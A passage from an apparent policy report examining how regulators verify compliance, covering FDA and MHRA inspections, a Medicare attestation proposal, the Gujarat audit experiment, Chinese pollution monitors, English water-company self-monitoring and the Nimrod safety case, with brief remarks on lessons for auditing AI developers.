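Lachman Consultants, a firm that advises drug companies, calls remote review of records before the visit a critical part of the model, but FDA's announcement does not mention it. By mid-May 2026 FDA had published no protocol for the visits, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence investigators have before they arrive.

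FDA also uses the visits to check whether a site's operations match its registration. A company might register a building as a warehouse and later start repackaging tablets there. An investigator could notice this within an hour, but a reviewer who asked only for warehouse records might never learn of it. FDA has not explained how investigators make the comparison, but says it will use the discrepancies to improve its risk models. Registers can be badly out of date. During the short-notice pilot in India, investigators arrived at one establishment and found that it had gone out of business.

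By late April, FDA had completed about 46 one-day assessments. Most ended with its best classification, "No Action Indicated", meaning investigators found no significant problems. Some lasted longer than a day because investigators had found significant problems. FDA did not publish how many assessments were in each group.

These results provide little evidence about whether the pilot works. FDA chose sites it expected to be safe, so it was likely to find few problems anyway. Even if all 46 assessments had been clean, the true rate of serious problems at similar sites could still be about 6%. An investigator can also miss a problem in one day that a longer inspection would find. FDA plans to measure how often visits are extended, but that rate reflects only problems the investigator noticed. A better test would be for a different team to fully inspect a random sample of these sites soon afterwards.

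Makary resigned less than a week after describing the pilot at an industry conference, according to Bioprocess Online (2026). FDA had planned to continue the pilot until the end of September 2026, but searches found no results after those for April. An August article by FDA (2026) on inspection reform does not mention the pilot. It says the agency carried out more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal year 2025, so FDA would need far more than 46 short visits to make much difference to its coverage.

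### Clinical-trial inspections in the UK

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects companies, universities, hospitals and others that run clinical trials in the UK. It checks whether they protect participants and produce reliable data. MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* sets out the usual steps, although their order can vary:

1. MHRA selects an organisation by risk, using its past inspections, its applications to run trials, recent changes to the organisation and outside intelligence.
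2. MHRA notifies the organisation, which has 30 days to send a dossier and a spreadsheet of its clinical trials.
3. The lead inspector reads the dossier and occasionally decides not to go ahead with the inspection.
4. If the inspection goes ahead, MHRA sets a date, asks for any further documents and draws up a plan with the organisation.
5. Inspectors select several trials, read their records and interview staff. They may also visit one or two of the places where doctors treated the participants.
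6. Inspectors summarise their findings in person, then grade each one as critical, major or other in a written report. The organisation replies with the actions it will take.

The dossier contains little evidence of performance. It consists mainly of organisation charts, lists of procedures and trials, and descriptions of facilities and contractors. Its main value is that inspectors can use it to choose which trials to examine, instead of leaving the choice to the organisation.

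For each trial they choose, inspectors can see the complete "trial master file", the records of how the organisation ran the trial, including emails. The organisation must give them direct access to any electronic systems that hold parts of it. MHRA can record a critical finding, its most serious grade, if the file is unavailable or too incomplete to inspect, so an organisation has little to gain by withholding a damaging file.

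Staff still have time between the notice and the visit to tidy the records. Giving inspectors direct access to the electronic systems helps if those systems log when someone changed a record. MHRA can also inspect with little or no notice when it suspects an organisation has broken the law, but it says it rarely does so.

MHRA does not explain why an inspector might cancel a visit after reading the dossier. The reason may be harmless, such as an organisation having no active trials, but the dossier alone could not show that trials were well run.

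Good access to records doesn't guarantee a strong response to what inspectors find. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) looked at American clinical-trial inspections, in which investigators examine records on site. From 2012 to 2020, FDA classified only 3% of these inspections as having found serious deficiencies. Some investigators were frustrated that problems they had identified, such as researchers not following the trial's protocol, did not lead to more serious classifications. For one common type of study supporting generic drugs, the regulations did not require researchers to follow the protocol or keep certain records. The 3% figure therefore reflects FDA's rules and how it classifies findings, in addition to how well researchers ran their trials.

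### Medicare's proposal for hospital outpatient departments

Medicare often pays more for a treatment at a hospital's outpatient department than for the same treatment at an independent doctor's office. A hospital that buys a clinic across town therefore has a financial reason to call it a department of the hospital. To receive the hospital rate, the clinic must meet "provider-based" rules meant to establish that it is part of the hospital.

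Hospitals could previously choose whether to attest that an off-campus department met these rules, according to Baker Donelson's *New Medicare Requirements for Off-Campus Provider-Based Departments*. A law passed in 2026 makes attestation compulsory from January 2028. Each off-campus department must also bill Medicare under its own identification number.

Mondaq (2026) describes a process that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed in July 2026. A hospital would complete a detailed checklist and submit it through a central electronic system. Software would compare the answers with information CMS already holds. CMS could then ask for supporting documents and, in some cases, verify them through a site visit or a remote audit.

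CMS can easily run automated checks on every attestation, and these should catch a wrong address or an owner that doesn't match its records. They are much less useful if the hospital has given CMS the same false information before. They also cannot show whether the hospital actually supervises the clinic's doctors, which a visitor could ask the doctors about. If CMS followed up only on attestations that failed the automated check, a hospital with consistent but false paperwork would be unlikely to be caught. Auditing a random sample of the rest would fix this and show how often the software misses false claims.

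New departments could start billing as soon as they submitted the attestation, so Medicare might pay for months before anyone looked at the evidence. CMS has also asked whether hospitals it has already approved should be able to certify that they still comply instead of submitting a full new attestation. That would save work, but a clinic may have changed since its approval.

The legal requirement to attest is final, but CMS's process for checking the attestations was still a proposal in July 2026. A later search found no final rule.

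### Who chooses the sample

| Check | What the organisation sends first | Who chooses what to examine |
|---|---|---|
| FDA records request | The records that FDA names | FDA |
| FDA video evaluation | Varies | FDA asks, but the company controls the camera |
| FDA one-day assessment | No published requirement | FDA chooses the site, and the investigator decides what to examine there |
| MHRA clinical-trial inspection | A dossier and a list of trials | MHRA inspectors choose the trials |
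| Medicare proposal | An attestation for each off-campus department | CMS chooses which attestations to follow up |

A regulator that chooses from an incomplete list can still miss the worst cases. A factory could leave a contaminated batch out of its summary, and FDA would not know to ask for that batch's records. To detect this, FDA could look for gaps in the batch numbers or compare the summary with the amount of ingredients the factory bought. MHRA already has organisations' applications to run trials, so its inspectors can check whether a trial is missing from the spreadsheet.

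CMS would have the most reliable list of off-campus departments because it pays their Medicare claims. Once each department has its own identification number, CMS can use its payment records to find every department that bills Medicare, then draw a random sample for site visits without relying on hospitals for the list.

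## Pollution: paid auditors, automatic monitors and water companies' own reports

Many regulators cannot visit every site often enough, so they make companies hire private auditors. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by reporting bad results. The same conflict would arise if AI developers chose and paid their own auditors. Pollution is a good way to test how much this conflict matters, because someone else can measure the same chimney or drain a few days later.

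Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such a test over two years in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were not enough and required plants with high pollution potential to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air and water, and send a report to the plant and the board.

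The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board trusted the audits so little that its staff barely reviewed them.

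### The audit experiment

The researchers worked with the board and included all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
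2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

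To score accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading for each pollutant with the repeat reading:

difference = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on the same scale. The researchers averaged the differences for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings all matched the repeat readings would score zero.

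Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the control group, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, a form of air pollution, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the repeat readings found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

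Across all pollutants, the new system removed most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat readings:

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

If auditors never reported a reading under the limit as over it, 34% of the passes in the control group were false, compared with 8% under the new system. About 65% of the readings that were actually over the limit passed in the control group, compared with 14% under the new system. A pass from an auditor hired by the plant was therefore weak evidence that the plant was following the rules.

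Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both groups at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that the firms still reported higher pollution at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come just from hiring more honest auditors.

Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have run their pollution filters for the audit and switched them off afterwards. That could explain part of the gap in the control group, but it explains the improvement poorly, because plants in the new system also knew their dates. Real emissions also would not cluster so closely below the limit on audit days.

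The comparison has other weaknesses. Around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the researchers did not choose the control plants for repeat readings entirely at random. When they adjusted for differences between plants that did and did not submit audits, the new system's effect on false passes shrank from 23 percentage points to 19. False reporting continued on a smaller scale. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings.

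### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The comparison excludes plants that were also in the researchers' separate experiment on inspections.

The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It did impose them, cutting off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. A regulator that rarely punished plants might have received more accurate audits without reducing pollution much.

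### Why the four parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the treatment group received all four parts of the package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. For example, no group had randomly assigned auditors without repeat checks. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of only about 30 plants each.

Duflo and her co-authors argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose them, even when somebody occasionally checks their work. A plant can secretly pay an assigned auditor for a good report if nobody checks. An auditor whose fee does not cover laboratory tests has a reason to skip them, whoever pays the fee.

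Paying auditors for accuracy is the easiest part to examine because it began only in the second year. The researchers found signs that it improved reporting further, but they did not randomise it, so the improvement could also have come from other changes. By then auditors had had a year to get used to the repeat checks, and some different firms had joined.

Higher fees alone probably do not explain the results. The new system paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the control group's average, but taking the measurements cost them an estimated 26,000 more. An auditor who only wanted money could have kept the higher fee and continued to invent numbers.

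Copying only one part of the system might not work. Gujarat's old rules already made plants change audit firms after three years, and auditors still filed false reports. The experiment also ran for only two years, on money the researchers had raised. A permanent scheme would need a levy on plants or public funding, and would give auditors and plants longer to find ways around it.

### More inspections did little

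The same team also tested whether the board could reduce pollution by visiting plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group, with the board assigning the extra visits at random. The sample covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments. Compliance rose only slightly.

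In a 2014 working paper on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the board was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. The extra visits would still count as a success if the board were judged by its visits and violations, which is the problem the OECD warned about when it advised against judging inspectorates that way.

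The extra visits did little because they often went to the wrong plants. Duflo and colleagues found that when the board's staff chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits were assigned at random, so they were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, which bore most of the penalties. The average inspection therefore cost plants in the treatment group only about half as much as in the control group, according to Duflo and colleagues' working paper.

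The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate relies on a mathematical model of how the board and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results. The researchers also found that the board had poor information about which plants were polluting and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

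The board's staff seem to have chosen better than CQC's risk scores did in England. This may be because Gujarat's inspectors were looking for plants whose pollution was several times a numerical limit, which is a clearer target than an overall rating. They may also have known the plants from earlier visits.

Random checks worked much better on auditors than on plants. An auditor usually covered several plants and did not know which readings the colleges would repeat, so each check gave the auditor a reason to report honestly on all of them. A random inspection covered only one plant, which faced little risk of punishment unless its pollution was extreme.

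### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

China's central government had a similar problem with its own officials. It rewarded local governments for meeting targets to reduce air pollution, but relied on them to report the results, as Guojun He explained in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). Until about 2012, cities counted their own "Blue Sky Days", on which pollution stayed below a set level. Earlier research found suspiciously many days just below the cut-off, according to *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), slides from an ABFER finance conference. Between 2013 and 2015, the central government built about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations in 367 cities.

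*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after monitoring became automatic and stayed higher. A principal-agent problem arises when one party depends on another whose interests differ, as the central government did on local officials.

Air pollution changes from day to day, so the researchers had to show that the air had not become dirtier. They used regression discontinuity, which compares readings just before and just after a cut-off, in this case the day a city's monitoring became automatic. Suppose a city reported 100 micrograms per cubic metre just before that day and 135 just after. New factories and extra traffic would usually raise pollution over months, so a sudden jump on that day suggests that the reporting had changed.

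Weather is also unlikely to explain the increase, because cities automated on different dates and the researchers combined 654 of these comparisons. A dust storm could cause a sudden jump in one city, but to produce the overall result, bad weather would have had to arrive repeatedly just as the new monitors started, then keep the readings high. If the whole increase came from better reporting, the old figures were only about 74% of the real pollution levels.

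Some of the missing 26% may reflect the change of equipment rather than lying by officials, since new equipment can give different readings from old equipment even when everyone is honest. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities where the air had actually been dirtier. Officials in dirtier cities had more to hide, which fits deliberate manipulation, but poorer cities may also have had worse equipment.

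Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after monitoring was automated, which suggests that residents had been taking too few precautions because false readings hid how bad the air was. Publicity about the new monitors may have contributed to the increase.

Like payroll data on nursing-home staffing, automatic readings are harder to falsify than a number on a form. But somebody has to buy, install and maintain the equipment, so a regulator that automates its measurements still has to check who controls the instruments. The ABFER slides discuss newer research on China in which a reform led to new collusive ties with monitors, followed by under-reporting.

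### English water companies test their own discharges

English water companies have even more control over the evidence than Gujarat's plants did, because they do much of the testing themselves. In 2009 the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, introduced "operator self-monitoring". Under this system, companies test the treated wastewater that leaves their sewage works (Water Briefing, a trade publication, 2026).

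The system has some protection against cheating. Water UK, the companies' trade body, says the teams running a sewage works are not told in advance when samples will be taken. The Environment Agency examines and audits the results and makes unannounced inspections, which more than doubled in number in 2025. Even so, Water UK wants the government to scrap self-monitoring because the public does not trust it.

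The public has good reason to distrust water companies. In 2019 Ofwat, which regulates their prices and services, found that Southern Water had manipulated samples at its sewage works between 2010 and 2017. Staff who knew a sample was due could make sure no treated wastewater was flowing when the sampler arrived, for instance by taking it away in tankers. The sampler then had nothing to test, and the works avoided a possible failure. Southern agreed to a package worth £126 million, nearly all of it in rebates to customers.

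In 2021 a court separately fined Southern £90 million for thousands of illegal sewage discharges. That is more than half of the £172 million in fines the Environment Agency has obtained from water and sewerage companies since 2015.

The Southern case shows that requiring surprise samples is not enough if the company's staff can find out the date. It also shows that treating a missing measurement as harmless is a weakness. A regulator could count unexplained "no flow" results as failures, or sample again the next day. It could also check how much sewage was entering the works at the time, since a busy works should rarely have nothing coming out.

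### What spill monitors recorded

Tests of treated wastewater miss sewage that never goes through treatment. Many English sewers carry rainwater as well as sewage, and when they fill up, storm overflows release the mixture into rivers or the sea. Companies have installed "event duration monitors", which record when each overflow starts and stops but not how much sewage comes out or what is in it.

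By the end of 2023, storm overflows across England had monitors. The monitors recorded about 464,000 spills that year, lasting 3.6 million hours in total. Earlier totals were lower partly because fewer overflows had monitors, and 2023 was also a wet year, so the annual totals alone cannot show whether companies were getting worse. They did show that overflows were spilling far more often than an emergency outlet should.

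More recent figures from Wales show the same problem. In 2025 almost a third of monitored overflows spilled between 40 and 99 times, and more than one in ten over 100 times, according to Nation.Cymru's *Data shows mixed picture for water company environmental performance*. The two Welsh companies recorded fewer spills than the year before. Their monitors had also become more reliable, which makes the fall more convincing because unreliable monitors can miss spills.

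The National Audit Office, which scrutinises government spending, found that no regulator was responsible for proactively inspecting wastewater equipment to prevent damage. It also reported that the Environment Agency and Ofwat were taking enforcement action against every wastewater company over its management of sewage. The Environment Agency has since increased its inspections of water companies' equipment and sites, carrying out more than 10,000 in 2025 to 2026. The agency's *Serious pollution incidents reduce* describes spill monitors as a powerful regulatory tool.

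### The joint report of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, the Drinking Water Inspectorate, the Environment Agency, Natural Resources Wales and Ofwat published their first joint report on the water industry in England and Wales. *Water industry performance insights* (2026) covers 17 companies, using data for 2025 and for the financial year to March 2026.

The results differ greatly between services. Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance* gives these figures, among others:

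- 99.97% of drinking-water tests met the required standards
- flooding of homes and businesses from sewers had fallen by 43% in recent years
- companies had 2,991 pollution incidents in 2025, of which 84 were serious
- companies failed to deliver 142 of 2,254 planned environmental improvements on time

The report combines data that the regulators already held, so it adds little new evidence about any single company, but it lets readers see the results together. The environment department, Defra, says in *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution* (2026) that failing companies could previously point to a good score from one regulator while doing badly with another.

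The Environment Agency also gives each of England's nine large water and sewerage companies one to four stars. The 2025 ratings look much worse than those for 2024, but serious pollution barely changed:

| England's nine large companies | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total stars, out of 36 | 19 | 16 |
| Companies with one star | 1 | 4 |
| Serious pollution incidents | 75 | 74 |

The incident counts come from the Guardian's coverage, as relayed by UA.News' *Eight English water companies receive low environmental ratings*. The total fell from 19 stars to 16 because Southern, South West and Yorkshire each dropped from two stars to one. Cook reports in *England's water companies post worst environmental score on record* that the Environment Agency told the BBC that tougher requirements contributed to the lower total, along with weaker results in some areas. The fall therefore cannot be read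 simply as a decline in performance.

Incident counts also depend on how hard regulators look. The regulators said their figures reflect greater scrutiny as much as underlying performance. Smart Water Magazine reported that serious incidents had risen by 60% the previous year, and that the Environment Agency listed more monitoring and inspection among the causes, along with stormy weather and poor maintenance. To tell these causes apart, the regulators could inspect a random sample of sites in the same way each year and track those results separately.

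Companies report many of the incidents themselves. The Environment Agency's *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026) shows that the star ratings include a measure of how well they do so, which gives a company some credit for reporting its own spills. But the ratings also penalise high numbers of incidents, so water companies have the same reason to under-report as nursing homes do. The stakes have grown since 2025, because a one-star rating or a single incident in the most serious category now blocks executives' bonuses. Defra expected six chief executives to lose their bonuses over the 2025 results.

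### Replacing self-monitoring

In 2025, after an independent commission reviewed the water industry, the UK government committed to ending operator self-monitoring. In its January 2026 white paper, it promised a move to "open monitoring", in which companies no longer assess their own performance. The water minister, Emma Hardy, told Parliament in March that this would involve more automation and public access to wastewater data in near real time (Hardy (2026), in *Water Companies*). Later that month, she said that the Environment Agency had supplied initial costs but her department still needed to do a detailed assessment.

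Automation suits some measurements better than others. A sensor can continuously track the flow of wastewater or its ammonia content. But the standard test for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste will remove from a river, takes five days in a laboratory, and somebody will still have to collect the samples. If the companies own and maintain the sensors, they will keep some control over the automatic readings too.

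Public data would let anglers, researchers and local residents look for suspicious patterns, such as a sensor that stops working whenever it rains. They could not easily tell whether a sensor was correctly calibrated, so the regulator would still need to test the sensors.

Ending self-monitoring also costs money. An earlier government announced the same change in January 2024. In *Response to the end of water companies self-monitoring sewage*, Woodard (2024) welcomed it on behalf of the Rivers Trust, an environmental charity. But he warned that after years of budget cuts the Environment Agency lacked the resources to take over, and that without new funding England could move from "self-policing to non-policing". The agency's extra inspections partly address this concern, but one visit to a sewage works cannot replace a year of regular samples.

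*Reforming the water sector* (2026), published on 4 November by Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, calls for clear standards for how often regulators inspect, funding from the companies they regulate, and enough verification of the data those companies supply. It also warns that the planned single water regulator could become too close to the industry. The government had not yet put its Water Bill before Parliament. Defra's *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds* says executives who hide sewage spills will face criminal liability. However, prosecutors would first need evidence that a spill had happened.

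The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to provide that verification. The regulator could choose and pay independent laboratories to repeat a random share of companies' readings without notice, then publish the differences. Repeating a fifth of readings was enough in Gujarat to support a large improvement, although the other parts of the package also contributed. The checks would work only if the laboratories visited soon after the company took its own sample and company staff could not learn the date beforehand.

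## The Nimrod aircraft and its safety case

A regulator can check a water company's results by taking another sample, but checking whether an aircraft is likely to catch fire is harder because such fires are rare. For risks like this, many regulators require a safety case, a format that OpenAI has also proposed for AI. One of the best-known safety case failures involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft.

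A safety case makes a claim, presents evidence, and gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A very small one might read:

- Claim: a fire in this bay will not destroy the aircraft.
- Argument: the crew will learn of a fire at once and put it out before it spreads.
- Evidence: last month's inspection found working detectors and extinguishers in the bay.

A reviewer can challenge each line separately. For example, the inspection may have covered a different aircraft, or the extinguishers may be too weak for burning fuel. In a real safety case, the main claim depends on many smaller ones, and engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed much of this approach in the 1990s.

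### Why industries moved away from fixed rules

Until 1974, British workplace safety law consisted mainly of separate rules for each industry. Officials added these rules after accidents, and they told companies exactly what to do. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains that the government could not keep such rules up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead and let companies choose how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but companies in high-risk industries widely adopted them to show that they complied.

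A 1965 law required safety cases for nuclear sites. Offshore oil followed in 1992, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

Another reason for the change, according to *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011), is that developers know more about their products than regulators do. A regulator might require extinguishers around every engine without knowing that one design lets fuel reach a hot pipe somewhere else. The aircraft's developers are more likely to know, but they also want the regulator to approve it, which is a problem when they write the safety argument themselves.

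### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the wider causes for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling. It could then have run back along the fuselage and leaked into the bay, where a duct carried air at about 400 degrees. Enemy forces nearby cut short the investigation of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but photographs and recording equipment survived. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's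 *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair about the source of the fuel, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it.

If the overflow explanation is right, the valve and the duct were both working as designed, so testing each part would have found no fault. Finding the danger required somebody to consider how the valve, the fuselage and the duct could interact, and a safety case should prompt that kind of analysis.

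### Who wrote it, who checked it and who signed

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Three organisations shared the work, according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team managed the contract and carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

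BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning it had not finished dealing with them, and 30% "unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. The fire hazard from the hot duct, H73, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

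The project team and QinetiQ could have found out by reading the reports. But the project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, without enough supervision, and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. An adviser who signs without reading is as likely to pass a bad safety case as a good one. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the signature therefore doesn't change the odds that the case is good. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, QinetiQ was not working for the company whose work it was meant to check, but this independence made no difference because QinetiQ didn't do the checking.

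The project team then rated the open hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have served as a warning.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, lists several statements in the safety case that were wrong:

| Statement in the safety case | What the aircraft and its records showed |
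|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

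Anyone who flew or maintained Nimrods could probably have corrected these statements. If the leak estimate referred to the whole aircraft, one leak a fortnight would imply 26 million flying hours a year, or about 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. The error would be smaller if the estimate referred to each coupling separately, but the authority still calls it far too optimistic.

### "Safe anyway"

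Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they already knew the aircraft was safe and were just documenting it.

A long record of safe flights is evidence of safety, but it is easy to overrate. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives a similar example of bad reasoning, in which a drone is judged safe because its last 100 flights went well. A drone that failed on 3% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 in a row. The Nimrod had flown far more than 100 times, but not always under the same conditions. British Aerospace had not permanently fitted the air-to-air refuelling equipment until about 1989, the RAF had used the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were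 ageing.

The RAF had already lost at least three Nimrods, including one that its crew ditched after failing to put out a fire. Those accidents had other causes and would not have revealed this hazard, but 30 years of leaking couplings might have. *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the review, criticises managers for failing to monitor trends in the leaks.

### The review's criticisms and remedies

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech, lists twelve faults. Many safety cases were long and repetitive, partly so that consultants could justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, the people writing the safety case often just collected design papers from decades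 earlier. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the process, but rarely whether the argument was right.

The people who knew most about the aircraft were usually left out of the safety case process. Few staff at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" if people used them properly, and he recommended keeping them with several changes:

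- rename them "risk cases", since their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety
- write them within the armed forces or the regulator instead of paying industry to do it
- give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role
- keep them short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk

The second change would bring in people who know the aircraft, but that would not have been enough here, because the MOD's own project team classed the fatal hazard as tolerable. Haddon-Cave also recommended an independent airworthiness authority, and the government announced plans for a military aviation authority in December 2009, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

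The new Military Aviation Authority kept safety cases and the name "safety case". Its *RA1205 Issue 8* requires one for every aircraft on the UK military register. A 2022 rule change also requires independent assurance of the safety case before an aircraft enters service. But the authority acknowledges in its manual that, even after the review, many safety cases became collections of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it.

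### A bad method or bad execution?

Haddon-Cave blamed poor execution, concluding that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. Hazard H73 is good evidence for this view, because the process had listed the fatal hazard and marked it as unfinished, but nobody completed the work. Earlier safety checks had done no better. The hot duct had been in the aircraft since about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment since about 1989, long before safety cases became compulsory.

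Critics object that the method has people argue for a conclusion they already want to reach. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her objections resemble Haddon-Cave's.

Similar failures in other industries support the critics. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, had already heard that outside consultants wrote safety cases and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. If different industries keep making the same mistakes, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

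Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because the offshore industry was already dangerous when Britain began requiring them there after a disaster.

Not everyone sees a special bias in safety cases. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* says that some companies present the same material for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require a safety case. He sees no systematic difference in how people assess it. This is one engineer's experience, but people who certify a product against fixed rules also want it to pass.

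Bad execution explains more of the loss of XV230, because the hazard was listed and three organisations failed to act on it. But the safety case may also have done harm. A reader who believed its claim that the bay had a fire suppression system had less reason to worry about a fire there, and would have been better off with no document.

### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Habli and colleagues found almost no research comparing safety cases with other ways of spending the same money on safety. The main study of whether safety cases are effective relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. Reports from large projects that used safety cases are "little more than detailed anecdotes". The three researchers work at York, where much of the method originated, so they have little reason to understate the evidence in its favour.

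A good comparison is difficult because companies keep their safety cases confidential, and few would pay to assure the same system twice by different methods. Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose each fleet of aircraft averages one serious accident every ten years, and safety cases halve that rate. A study would have to follow about 90 fleets with safety cases and 90 without for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

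Habli and colleagues suggest also studying the steps between writing a safety case and preventing accidents. For aircraft software, they outline a study comparing a safety case, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would first measure whether engineers understood the dangers better, then count safety incidents over five years. A safety case that didn't change anyone's understanding would be unlikely to prevent accidents.

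Some engineers try to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, for example by assigning probabilities to its parts. These techniques also lack testing. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that their inventors usually support them with an example that gives a plausible result, rather than with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

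### Stating what would defeat the argument

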